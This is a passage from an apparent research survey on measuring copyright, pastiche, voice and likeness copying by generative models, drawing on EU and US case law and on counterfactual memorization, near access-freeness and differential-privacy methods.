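PSALM's pastiche evaluator is already out of date. Scharrenberg and Sun based it on an advocate general's opinion in *Pelham II*, a long dispute over a sample from a Kraftwerk recording. The evaluator gives the most weight to how well and how skilfully a text evokes the source's style, then to whether it pays tribute to the source. On 14 April 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union gave its own definition of pastiche. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU Clarifies the ‘Pastiche’ Exception Under EU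 Copyright Law*, a pastiche must recall an existing work, differ perceptibly from it, and use its protected elements in a recognizable artistic or creative dialogue with it.

A skilful imitation could do well on PSALM without any such dialogue with its source. Electron Libre reports that the court refused to make pastiche a catch-all exception or a cover for plagiarism. This refusal matters for chatbots because they can imitate almost any writer on request.

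The court's test suits measurement better than most in one respect, because an evaluator doesn't have to find out what the user or developer intended. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *CJEU: Pelham II and the notion of "pastiche"* explains that courts should judge pastiche objectively, and that it's enough if someone who knows the earlier work can recognize the pastiche. An evaluator could therefore ask readers who know the source whether they see a dialogue with it in the model's output.

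The pastiche exception covers new works that use protected elements, so it doesn't show that EU law protects style. Someone who borrows only a style may not need an exception. Scharrenberg and Sun argue that an author's creative choices include narrative voice and sentence structure, partly on the basis of research that identifies authors by features such as sentence length. But a feature that helps identify an author doesn't necessarily belong to that author. In their style evaluator, they instruct the judge model to ignore what the text is about when comparing vocabulary, so two unrelated books written in short, plain sentences could get a high score. Evaluators should therefore report style separately from plot and character. A high style score might still be relevant to Judge Chhabria's theory of market dilution, which doesn't require any copying in the output.

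### Checking the judge model against people

Scharrenberg and Sun checked whether PSALM gives consistent answers. They wrote 50 pairs of texts, five for each evaluator, to represent the five levels of similarity, and had the judge model score every pair five times. Of the 250 scores, 237 were within 0.2 of the intended one. The character and pastiche evaluators did worst, averaging 0.64 on pairs that should have scored 0.8. Overall, the results show that the judge model mostly follows the instructions. But the researchers decided themselves what each pair should score, and they say that no lawyers or literary experts have validated the scores.

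Past court decisions are a limited source of human verdicts on similarity. Courts decided many cases on access or fair use instead, and the famous cases are probably in language models' training data. A judge model that gets *Nichols* right may have memorized the outcome. Decisions published after the model's training would be a fairer test, but there won't be many of them.

Collecting new verdicts would be a better approach. Copyright lawyers could mark which elements of each source the law protects, and ordinary readers, whose reactions matter for substantial similarity, could then compare the texts. The pairs should include model outputs and their sources, along with controls such as two novels in the same genre whose authors worked independently. The controls would show how often the judge model flags copying where there was none. Raters should not know which pairs are controls.

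The percentage of verdicts on which people and the judge model agree can be misleading. Scharrenberg and Sun cite research in which GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time about the quality of chatbot answers. But if people find copying in only 10% of pairs, a judge model that always answers "no copying" will agree with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

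The judge model that always outputs "no" gets a kappa of zero because its agreement is exactly what chance would produce. Software does seem able to partly measure story similarity. Scharrenberg and Sun report that an earlier program, AIStorySimilarity, had correlations of 0.72 to 0.85 with human ratings of plot and character. However, the raters judged how similar the stories were, not whether one had taken too much protected expression from the other.

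Evaluators also need to know how often people agree with each other. If two copyright lawyers reach the same verdict on 70% of difficult pairs, a judge model that agrees with each of them 70% of the time performs about as well as a third lawyer could.

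## Measuring copied voices, likenesses and personas

Copyright protects a novelist's characters but not the novelist's own face or voice. People who object to an AI imitation of themselves usually have to rely on the right of publicity, which in many US states lets them control commercial use of their identity. In 2001, California's supreme court borrowed the idea of transformative use from copyright to create a test for this right, but the two tests have since diverged.

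### The California test

The artist Gary Saderup made a charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges and earned $75,000 by selling it on prints and T-shirts. The company that owned the comedians' publicity rights sued him. In *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.*, Mosk (2001) wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court. He tried to reconcile those rights with free speech by asking whether the likeness is one of the "raw materials" of an original work or "the very sum and substance" of it. Saderup lost because he had used his skill to make a conventional portrait.

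Mosk described the inquiry as "more quantitative than qualitative". Courts ask whether the imitation or the artist's own contribution predominates, and they should not judge the quality of that contribution. In close cases, they can also ask whether the work gets most of its value from the celebrity's fame. If it doesn't, the celebrity generally has no claim, but a work that does may still be transformative.

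The California Supreme Court applied the same test in *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003) and reached the opposite result. A comic book had two villains named Johnny and Edgar Autumn, with the long white hair and albino features of the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter. But the Autumns were half human and half worm, in a story with giant worms and singing cowboys. The court called them "less-than-subtle evocations" of the Winters but still held that the First Amendment protected the comic. It reasoned that fans who wanted pictures of the Winters would not be satisfied with these drawings.

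Mosk took only the first fair use factor from copyright. He doubted that the amount taken meant much for a face, and he thought a separate market test would add nothing once a work was transformative. Since *Warhol*, copyright's version of the test has depended mainly on the purpose of a use, while California's still depends mainly on what the artist added to the likeness. Mosk gave Warhol's celebrity portraits as an example of work that might pass California's test. In *Winter* it made no difference how the publisher had marketed the comic, or whether the comic was a parody or a satire, though both can matter a great deal in copyright.

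A test of content should be easier to measure than a test of purpose. The court in *Winter* wrote that judges can often decide by looking at the work and comparing it with an actual likeness of the person.

### The college football games

However, judges disagreed about the same video games. Electronic Arts left players' names out of its *NCAA Football* series but gave many of them the height, weight and shirt number of a real college player. In *Hart v. Electronic Arts* (2013), a federal appeals court held that this wasn't transformative. The digital Ryan Hart played football for Rutgers, as the real one had, in a realistic stadium. Users could change his appearance, but the court didn't think this made the game transformative. Two months later, another appeals court ruled the same way in quarterback Sam Keller's case against the same company.

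Both appeals courts split two to one. The trial judges had also disagreed: one ruled for Electronic Arts and the other for Keller. The dissenting appeals judges wanted to consider each game as a whole, including everything the company had created, while the majorities focused on what the game did with one player. *Transformative Use Musings* (Soocher, 2013) describes this as a continuing debate in publicity cases. Copyright law has the same difficulty deciding whether to measure copying against the whole work or a part of it. One quarterback is a tiny part of a football game, but nearly everything about the digital quarterback was a literal copy.

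Critics complain that the test gives unpredictable results, and these cases support them. The *California Civil Jury Instructions (CACI)* quote a description of the defence as "essentially a balancing test", but nobody has said how to weigh the two sides. Publicity law also doesn't systematically include copyright's safeguards for speech, such as fair use and the rule that ideas are free for everyone, as Peles pointed out in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*.

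### Cloned voices

In 2019 and 2020 the voice actors Linnea Sage and Paul Lehrman sold recordings to anonymous buyers on the freelance site Fiverr, for $400 and $1,200. The buyers allegedly worked for Lovo, a company that sells AI narration, and promised to use the recordings only for internal tests or research. In 2023 the actors heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating a podcast. They found that Lovo was offering customers copies of both their voices, under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

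In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*, Oetken (2025) dismissed the actors' copyright claims over what the clones of their voices produced. The Copyright Act allows anyone to make a new recording that imitates the sounds of an old one, however good the imitation, and it doesn't protect a voice as such. Sage, one of the actors, could still sue over a presentation in which Lovo had played part of her actual recording. Oetken also let both actors pursue claims under a New York law that prohibits using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Because Lovo had asked him to dismiss the case at the start, he had to assume the actors' account was true.

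Oetken's reasoning is useful for deciding what to measure. He treated recognition as the central issue, and distinguished taking a whole voice from taking separate attributes such as tone or pitch. Showing only that two voices had the same average pitch would therefore prove very little. The made-up names didn't help Lovo, since people could still recognize the voices. As evidence, the actors had declarations from people in their industry and Lovo's own claim that its clones were "practically indistinguishable" from the real voice.

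A Lovo customer could type a new sentence and hear it in Lehrman's voice, as the company advertised. The actors didn't claim that the software had reproduced any of their recordings. Persona copying, meaning output that reproduces a real person's recognizable voice, likeness, name or manner, differs from regurgitation because the model doesn't have to repeat any training item. To produce new sentences in a recognizable voice, the model must have learned a pattern that applies to sentences outside its training data, which is generalization. The output could therefore copy a person even if every extraction test found nothing and every measure of new wording gave a perfect score.

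A voice may also come from the user's input, since some systems can imitate a speaker from a short sample. An evaluator should record whether the model received a sample, only a name, or neither, because a clone made from an uploaded recording is not evidence that the model learned that person's voice in training.

### Isbell v. Suno and proposed laws

The service Suno generates songs from written prompts. In August 2026 the singer Jason Isbell and three other musicians sued it in Boston under publicity laws and an Illinois biometric data law, without making any copyright claim. Their complaint, *Isbell v. Suno, Inc* (2026), states that none of its claims depends on Suno reproducing a recording. According to FindLaw, the musicians also don't claim to own a genre. They allege that Suno made "voiceprints", numerical representations of their vocal characteristics, without the consent that Illinois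 requires. The ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law* reports similar claims against Google and Uncharted Labs.

The musicians' lawyers prompted Suno with only musicians' names. For "Ed Calle", a Florida saxophonist, Suno produced two Latin jazz songs and a picture of a saxophone in the shadow of palm trees. For "Buddy Guy", it produced Chicago blues with vocals that the complaint compares to his in timbre and phrasing. The lawyers argue that because the prompts contained only a name, everything else that identifies the musician must come from Suno's design and training.

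That is a good argument about the source, for the same reason that "videogame, plumber" was a good prompt for testing whether an image generator had learned Mario. It doesn't show that anyone would recognize the musician, since many saxophonists play Latin jazz. The lawyers already knew whose name they had typed, and Suno had titled both of the Calle songs "Ed Calle".

Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, reports that sixteen more plaintiffs, including The Chicks, joined on 24 November. The next day, the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss because the new filing had replaced the complaint it challenged, so the denial doesn't indicate who will win. The new complaint also covers Suno's latest model, v6, which the company says it trained only on licensed music. The plaintiffs reply that a record label can license a recording without licensing the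 performer's identity. Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action* notes that the plaintiffs cite Suno's own deal with Warner, which gives participating artists control over the use of their names and voices.

Legislation may simplify some of these disputes. The NO FAKES bill would create a federal right against unauthorized digital replicas. The 2025 version covered highly realistic replicas that are readily identifiable as a particular person, with exceptions for parody and satire. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*, the current bill passed the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, but the full Senate had not taken it up by 21 November. Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to protect everyone, famous or not, against realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice, also with exceptions for parody and satire. An evaluator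 can test whether a replica is realistic and whether people can identify the person it imitates.

### Speaker verification and face recognition

Speaker-verification software turns each of two recordings into an embedding and compares the embeddings, often by cosine similarity. If the score is above a threshold, the program treats the speakers as the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the program miss more true ones. Developers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false-match and missed-match rates are equal. For good systems it is around 1% on interview clips of celebrities. Face recognition is more accurate. In US government tests on good-quality photographs, the best programs miss fewer than 1% of true matches even when they accept only one stranger in a million.

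These rates mostly come from comparing randomly chosen people. The false-positive rate will probably be higher among singers of the same sex, accent and genre. Background instruments also make voices harder to compare.

The matched comparison used in memorization testing also works for voices. To test an output for Isbell's voice, an evaluator could compare it with recordings of Isbell and of 99 similar singers. If the output is closest to Isbell, the p-value is 0.01. But some voices are so typical that many recordings will resemble them, so the evaluator should also check how often Isbell is the closest match for songs generated from prompts that don't name him.

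The program that measures the clone should be independent of the one that made it. Many voice-cloning systems use a speaker embedding as their target, so scoring their output with the same embedding would tend to give results that are too high. An embedding of a singer's voice is also a numerical representation of vocal characteristics, much like the voiceprints in the lawsuit, so an evaluator may need the singer's consent to make one in Illinois.

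Software and people can disagree about who is recognizable. People can easily recognize a caricature that a face-recognition program fails to match, because the artist has changed the proportions that the program measures. Film characters can raise a similar problem. The actress Q'orianka Kilcher accused Disney and James Cameron of using her face to design the blue-skinned, non-human main character in *Avatar*. A federal judge dismissed her suit in September 2026 but let her amend it, according to Law360's *Disney, Cameron Beat Actress' 'Avatar' Likeness Suit, For Now*. A low similarity score from a program trained on human photographs would be weak evidence against a claim like hers, and a high score wouldn't show that audiences noticed the resemblance.

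### Authorship attribution

For writing, the closest equivalent is authorship attribution, which compares habits that writers rarely think about, such as how often they use "the", "upon" or "but". One common measure is Burrows's Delta. For each of the most frequent words, the evaluator works out how far a text's usage is above or below the average for a reference collection, in standard deviations. These are the z-scores. Then

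Delta = (1 ÷ n) × Σ |z of the output − z of the author|

where n is the number of words compared. If the output has z-scores of 1.0, −0.5 and 0.2 for three words, and an author has 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5, Delta is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3) ÷ 3, or about 0.23. Another author with −0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 would be at 1.1, so the first is a much better match. Real tests use a hundred words or more.

In 2013 Patrick Juola used this kind of evidence to compare *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a crime novel by the unknown Robert Galbraith, with books by J. K. Rowling and three other novelists. Rowling was the best match overall, and she later admitted writing the book. But a program choosing among four authors will pick one of them even if a fifth wrote the book. A newspaper had already received a tip about Rowling, which made the result much more convincing than the comparison alone.

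Attribution is more useful for showing what a model has learned than for supporting a legal claim. California's statute lists a person's name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness, but not a manner of writing. A model might also imitate a columnist's jokes and favourite subjects perfectly while using "the" and "but" in its own way. Readers would then recognize her in the text, but Delta would not attribute it to her.

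### A blind identification test

Since recognition by people is what matters most, the most direct measurement is to ask people. An evaluator could test a music generator like this:

1. Choose ten musicians who are similar in genre, period, sex and instrument, and generate songs from each name.
2. Remove the names from titles, lyrics and descriptions, and hide any picture. (Houghton reports that one song for "Willie Colón" put his name in the lyrics.)
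3. Recruit listeners who know all ten musicians, and give each listener a different song.
4. Ask which of the ten it most resembles, without revealing which name produced it.

Suppose 9 of 20 listeners choose correctly. Pure guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the probability of doing at least this well by luck is

P(9 or more correct) = Σ (20 choose k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20−k) = 0.00006

with k running from 9 to 20. Luck is a very poor explanation. But with only 20 listeners, the true rate of recognition could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 68%, so the test is much better at showing that people recognize the musicians than at showing how often.

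The calculation also assumes that listeners spread their guesses evenly. Suppose all 20 songs were generated from the name "Buddy Guy", and listeners choose him half the time whatever they hear, because he is the most famous of the ten. They would get nine or more right about 75% of the time without recognizing anything. Using each name for two of the 20 songs prevents this, because someone who always answers "Buddy Guy" would be right only 10% of the time.

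A few comparison groups would make the result easier to interpret:

| What listeners hear | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Real but little-known recordings by the ten musicians | The best score anyone could reasonably expect |
| Songs generated from the musicians' names | The main result |
| Songs generated from a description of each musician's style, without the name | How far style alone identifies the musician |
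| Songs generated from the genre alone | How often listeners find a resemblance where nobody asked for one |

If listeners identify only half of the real recordings, 45% for the generated ones is very high. The third group would help to test Suno's defence. According to Houghton, the company says its current models turn an artist's name into a general description of musical characteristics. If so, typing the name should produce songs that are no more recognizable than those from an equally general description. If listeners recognize the artist much more often in the songs made with the name, the model is probably using something more specific about the person.

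This test uses fans as listeners, which works for a famous singer. Most of the public had never heard of Lehrman or Sage, but Oetken still let their claims proceed on evidence from colleagues. For people like them, an evaluator should recruit listeners who know the person's work, and say so when reporting the result.

### What was added, and the problem of parody

High recognition alone doesn't decide the result of the California test. People could recognize both the Three Stooges on Saderup's T-shirts and the Winter brothers drawn as worms. The test also considers what the artist added, and there is no standard way to measure that.

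The opinions suggest some experiments. *Winter* asked whether fans would accept the comic as a substitute for ordinary pictures of the musicians, and an evaluator could ask fans directly. Mosk's question about fame is harder to test, but an evaluator could generate the same song in the singer's voice and in an unfamiliar voice of similar quality, then compare how many people finish each version. If 60% finish the first and 20% the second, most of the appeal comes from the voice, but if 55% finish the second, most of it comes from the song. Neither experiment would bind a court, and Mosk allowed that a work may be transformative even if it sells because of the celebrity.

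Parody is the hardest case because it has to be recognizable to work. Suppose a comedian uses a clone of a senator's voice in a song mocking the senator's vanity, and a swindler uses the same clone to endorse a fake bank. Speaker verification could give both recordings the same score, and listeners could identify the senator equally often. A human impressionist usually exaggerates the voice, which gives an evaluator something to measure, but a clone doesn't have to, so the comedian's entire contribution may be in the words.

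A court that followed the majorities in the football cases might look mainly at the cloned voice and find it a literal copy, while one that followed the dissents would consider the whole song. The second approach seems better for parody, since Mosk wrote that the right to lampoon celebrities "must be given broad scope", and the joke makes no sense without the senator. An evaluator can at least ask listeners, without prompting, what the recording is about. If most mention the senator's vanity, that is good evidence that the song comments on him. Some will miss the joke and think he really sang it, and the evaluator should report how many.

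## Asking whether the output would exist without the source

Listeners who recognize a singer in a generated song can't tell whether the model learned the resemblance from that singer's recordings or would have produced it without them. Text has the same problem. *DCS* (2026), a paper on detecting infringement, asks whether a model's outputs would change if its developer removed a particular work from the training data, because similarity alone is "not a causal notion".

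Courts ask much the same question about people in copyright cases. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court imagined two poets who know nothing of each other and write identical poems. Both poems are original, and neither poet has copied. A judge can't observe what a poet would have written without having read an earlier poem, but researchers can test this in a model by retraining it without a particular work, at least if the model is small.

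### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a training item x as

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

Performance here is the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly given the preceding tokens. Suppose three small models trained on a news story predict 62%, 60% and 58% of its tokens, and three trained without it predict 31%, 30% and 29%. The score is the difference between the averages, 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. For a stock-market notice written from a template, the averages might be 90% and 87%, for a score of only 0.03. The models trained on the notice predict it more accurately than the story, but they would have predicted it nearly as well without that copy in their training data.

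Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three text collections, each model on a random quarter of the documents. Every document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so the same 400 models could score all the documents in a collection. LiRA's reference models work the same way. A news report in capital letters scored 0.65, a story about a suspended Texas student 0.28 and template notices about share options 0.04. Rankings from separate groups of models agreed closely once each group had about 100 models. *TRAP* (2026) notes that a single pair of models, each trained on half the data, gives an estimate that is right on average but very noisy.

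Researchers can also use the same models to measure how much one training document improves accuracy on a different text, including a generated one. This is closer to what a court wants to know about an output. Training on one version of a news agency's story about Pope Benedict's memoirs raised accuracy on another website's nearly identical version by 12 percentage points. Most training documents had almost no effect on any given text.

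Counterfactual memorization is designed to give low scores to text that occurs in many places. Among documents with near-duplicates, scores fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (the correlation was −0.39), because the models trained without one copy had usually seen another. This can give the wrong answer for copyright. If researchers removed one copy of *Harry Potter* from a collection that held hundreds, the score might be close to zero, even though Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce the book almost in full. An evaluator has to remove every copy at once. The models were also very small by current standards, with about 112 million weights, and were trained on their data 60 times over, so their scores are weak evidence of how much a commercial model memorizes.

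### Why learning can require memorization

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that for some data, a model can generalize well only by memorizing, so memorization is not always a failure to generalize.

Suppose a program learns to tell birds from other animals, and its training photographs include a single kiwi, which doesn't look much like the other birds. If more kiwis will appear later, memorizing that this picture shows a bird will help the program classify them. If the picture is a fluke that will never recur, memorizing it is useless but does little harm. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the program does best to memorize both kinds of picture. This matters when data has a long tail, with a few common kinds of item and very many rare ones.

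Feldman works through a case with 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 kinds of item, whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. With ten categories to choose from, the best possible program is wrong about 15% of the time, and one that doesn't fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

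The theorem concerns labels, however. The program has to memorize that the picture shows a bird, but it needn't be able to redraw the picture. Haviv and colleagues similarly argue that this whole line of research proves a model must keep some information about its training data, but can't establish whether that information is protected expression. A chatbot may have to memorize the verdict in an obscure trial to answer questions about it, but it doesn't need the reporter's sentences. So Feldman's result is a good reason not to count every memorized fact as a defect, but it does little to justify a model reciting a novel. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that it is unclear how far such theories apply to typical datasets.

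### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turn the counterfactual into a limit that a developer could promise to respect. For each copyrighted work, they compare the model with a "safe" model trained without access to that work. The model is k-near access-free if, for every such work, prompt and output,

P(output | prompt, model) ≤ 2^k × P(output | prompt, safe model)

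The same limit then holds for any group of outputs, such as everything that a court would find substantially similar to the work.

Suppose the safe model gives a page of a novel a probability of 2^-200, and k is 20. The real model can then give it a probability of at most 2^-180, so in practice nobody will see it. But if the safe model gives a single line a probability of 2^-20, or about one in a million, the same k lets the real model print that line every time. A value of k is therefore meaningful only relative to how improbable the work is under the safe model. If a user pastes the page into the prompt and asks for it back, both models will reproduce it, and the limit still holds. Vyas and colleagues think this is the right result, since nobody blames a word processor for what people paste into it.

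Training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical, so the method splits the data into two halves that share no works and trains one model on each. For any work, at least one of the two models was trained without it. The method then gives each output the lower of its two probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the paper's example, the first model outputs one poem half the time, the second outputs a different poem half the time, and otherwise they behave identically. Each poem has a probability of zero in one of the models, so the combined model never outputs either. Everything else becomes twice as likely as it was, so k equals 1.

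They tested a related method on small image generators, after adding many copies of two pictures to the training data. The method rejects any image whose probability under the full model exceeds its probability under a model trained on half the data by more than a set factor. With a limit of 500 bits, or a factor of 2^500, it rejected 3.5% of the images, and neither picture turned up in 2,000 samples. Even so large a factor can still block exact copies, because they estimate that a safe model would produce one of these exact pictures with a probability of about 2^-7680. A recognizable variant would be far more probable than an exact copy, and might still infringe.

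He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to large language models in *Anchored Decoding*. They consider filtering the data and retraining too expensive, so they use a small model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text as the safe model. At each token, they blend its predictions with those of a stronger model, such as Llama 3.1 70B, and lean towards the small model when the two differ too much. On passages from 16 novels, this closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the two models, while the text stayed nearly as fluent as the stronger model's. However, their main version limits only the average divergence, so an occasional output can exceed the limit by a lot. Their measures of copying count shared words and characters, so they would miss a borrowed plot.

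### How a model can keep the promise and still copy

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that near access-freeness doesn't prevent verbatim copying. One proof exploits the rescaling step. It uses a training method that secretly builds a lookup table, so that a model prints a book whenever the prompt describes the book's ideas. When a user asks for advice in rhyme about getting on in life, the half-model that trained on Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* prints it with a probability of 1. The other half-model never saw the book and gives it a probability of, say, 10^-100. Taking the lower of the two probabilities for each output leaves 10^-100 for the book and zero for everything else, so rescaling raises the book's probability to 1. The guarantee still technically holds, because it allows k to vary with the prompt, but for this prompt k is about 332, which is too high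 to rule out anything.

The second proof works even if k is the same for every prompt, because a user can ask more than once. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a coin toss, while the real model answers the nth prompt with the nth bit of a book. No answer is more than twice as likely as it would be from the safe model, so k is 1, but a user can still collect the whole book by sending one prompt for each bit.

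Nobody would build these models, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may be useful in practice. But Cohen also describes a successful attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on more realistic models, in this case image generators. Repeatedly prompting with only a picture's original caption raised the chance of getting a copy from 0.40% to 13.64%. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi had altered the protection method somewhat, so the result is strong but not conclusive evidence against the method.

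There is also a legal objection. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a defendant who copied a plaintiff's work can't escape liability by pointing to another source that would have served just as well, and Cohen agrees. A model that trained on a poem and then outputs it had access to the poem, regardless of what another model would have done. A low k can make copying unlikely, but any copy the model does produce is still not an independent creation.

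### Blameless users and differential privacy

Engineers who want to make a compatible product without copying sometimes use a clean room. One team receives a description of what the original product does but never sees the product itself. Cohen's definition imagines the user of a model in a similar position:

1. Remove a copyrighted work, and everything derived from it, from the training data, and train the model on the rest.
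2. Find the probability that the user, working with this model, ends up with something substantially similar to that work or to any other that the data gives no access to.
3. Call the user β-blameless if this probability is at most β, whichever work was removed.
4. The training method gives clean-room protection if every β-blameless user of the real model has at most a small probability, κ, of copying any copyrighted work.

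The definition protects a user who asks for rhyming advice, however many prompts it takes, but not one who pastes in a novel and asks for it back, because that user would also copy the novel in the clean room.

Differential privacy can provide this protection under certain conditions. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing one training item can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε is stricter. (A common version allows a small extra probability, δ.) "Any result" includes whatever people later do with the model, which is why asking many questions doesn't defeat the guarantee. Cohen proves that for a β-blameless user

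P(copying) ≤ (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

where N is the number of copyrighted works that the training data gives access to.

If ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0, the multiplier is about 30 million. A user whose β is one in a billion then has at most a 3% risk of copying. If β is one in a million, the limit is 30, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. (Cohen suggests that one in a million would do for someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk, but the formula requires about three in a billion.) Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β between one in a billion and one in a million, but nobody, including the user, can check this.

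The theorem also requires that at most one training item derive from any given copyrighted work. The data could include the cover of *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. For a popular novel, this would mean finding every review, fan page and study guide that reproduces any of its protected expression. Cohen thinks this is feasible, though expensive, for tens of thousands of items, which may be enough to adapt an existing model. For the amount of data needed to train a large model from scratch, Cohen thinks it is hopeless.

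Private training also lowers accuracy, as Feldman's theory predicts, because a private method can't memorize the label of a single rare example. Feldman cites an experiment on photographs of house numbers in which ordinary training reached 92.8% accuracy and private training reached 82.7%.

### How much the original shortens the description

The methods so far change what a model has seen. Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, ask instead how much easier the new work is to produce for someone who has the original. They measure this with computer programs:

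derivation similarity = cost of producing the new work without the original − cost of producing it with the original

The plaintiff writes the shortest program she can that uses the original, and the defendant writes the shortest he can that doesn't. Each program's score is its length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time. Both may use agreed background material, including facts, ideas and the unprotected parts of both works, without it counting toward the score.

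Suppose a disputed story takes 400,000 bits to write out in full. With access to the original, a program that copies it, changes the names and replaces one chapter might take 50,000 bits, a saving of 350,000. If the defendant had written the story independently, access might save a few hundred bits. Rearranging the chapters would hide the copying from many comparisons of wording, but it would barely change the saving because a short instruction can reverse it.

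*Feist*, the case with the two poets, was about telephone directories. Feist's directory had 46,878 listings, of which 1,309 were identical to Rural's. Names and numbers in alphabetical order aren't protected, so they go into the background, where both programs can use them. Access to Rural's directory then saves almost nothing, which agrees with the court's finding that Feist hadn't infringed.

Scheffler and colleagues report that their measure agrees with the courts in every case they examined. But in all six cases they analyse in detail, the disputed similarity did not infringe, and they took the background largely from the courts' findings. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the score is high when there is infringement. The judge must also still decide what belongs in the background, which is the hardest question. No procedure can find the shortest possible program in general,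 so the score depends on how hard each side searches for one.

A language model could provide a rough substitute, because −log₂ of the probability it gives a text is the text's length in bits when compressed with that model. Vyas and colleagues note that their k corresponds to derivation similarity for the same reason. An evaluator could use a model that has seen neither work to measure the new work's compressed length twice, first with a list of the original's unprotected ideas in the prompt and then with the original added. If the length falls from 12,000 bits to 4,000, access to the original saves 8,000 bits. Adding another novel of the same genre instead might save 1,000 bits, so the evaluator should test that too.

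### Removing a work and its traces

In the OpenAI litigation, the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. Removing them one at a time would mean training 10.8 million models. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls retraining expensive and impractical, and suggests using unseen strings of about the same frequency to estimate the result without the source. Matched controls are a similar shortcut. Vyas and colleagues also suggest using a model trained only on data older than the work, which guarantees that the data contains no copies or reviews of it, but such a model also lacks everything else written since.

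Removing a famous character may be harder than removing a text. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons photographs, with no copyrighted pictures of Marvel, Disney or Lucasfilm characters. Given the characters' names, it still drew recognizable versions of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader. Photographs of toys or costumes might explain this, or the part of the system that interprets prompts might have learned about the characters elsewhere. Either way, an evaluator who used CommonCanvas as the model that had never seen Spider-Man would conclude that other generators' pictures of him depended very little on Marvel's work.

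An evaluator can also remove too much. If all fiction about young wizards were removed along with *Harry Potter*, the difference between the models would include the effect of the whole genre, which Rowling doesn't own.

### Dependence and transformation

In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, the economists Liang and Lu (2026) propose that an output should infringe a work if the model could not have generated it without that work in its training data. Their example is a passage that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*. The passage copies none of the book's sentences, so it would normally be lawful today, but ChatGPT might not have been able to write it without McCarthy's work.

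Liang and Lu's test can also excuse copying. In one of their mathematical models, works are points in space and a generator can produce any blend of the works it has. Suppose three works lie on a line at 0, 4 and 10, so the generator can produce every output from 0 to 10. Without the work at 10, it can't go above 4, and without the work at 0, it can't go below 4. Only the output at 4 is still possible whichever work is removed, because the generator can blend it from the other two. An exact copy of the middle work therefore passes the test, while every new output fails. Liang and Lu acknowledge that an output can resemble a work without relying on it, or rely on it without resembling it.

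Whether an output depends on its source is also a poor measure of whether it transforms that source. Courts treated both 2 Live Crew's "Pretty Woman" and Google's book search as transformative, but the song could not have existed without Roy Orbison's, and Google could not have shown snippets of books it hadn't scanned.

| | Further purpose or different character | Same purpose and character |
|---|---|---|
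| Depends on the source | 2 Live Crew's parody; Google's book search | A pirated novel |
| Would exist without it | A new novel in a familiar genre | The second of two identical poems |

A counterfactual test separates the rows of this table, and the first fair use factor separates the columns. The second poet copied nothing and so doesn't need a fair use defence, even though the second poem adds nothing to the first.

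Dependence on the source can help the defendant if the work is a parody. Under *Campbell*, a parody has a better claim to borrow than a satire because it needs the particular song it mocks. An evaluator could test for that need by asking a model to write the same joke around a different song. If the joke works just as well, the original was probably just a convenient way to get attention, which is a weaker justification for borrowing.

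## Measuring novelty across a model's output

Failing to find copied text in a model's output is not evidence that the model has generalized, since a program that types random letters copies nobody either, but hasn't learned to write. Finding no copies is also not good evidence that the model memorized nothing, because even the matched comparison from Cooper and colleagues can miss memorized text.

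Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, distinguish novelty from fidelity, which people often confuse, in diffusion models, image generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step. Novelty means that the pictures aren't copies of training data, and fidelity means that they are as realistic and varied as real ones. A model generalizes only if it has both, because it could achieve perfect novelty without fidelity by producing pure noise, or high fidelity without novelty by copying its training data.

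### New runs of words

N-gram novelty is the share of a text's n-word sequences that appear nowhere in the training data. In 2021 McCoy and colleagues applied this measure to language models with a system called RAVEN, which they also used to look for new sentence structures. Search indexes such as infini-gram later made the measure practical for training sets of trillions of tokens.

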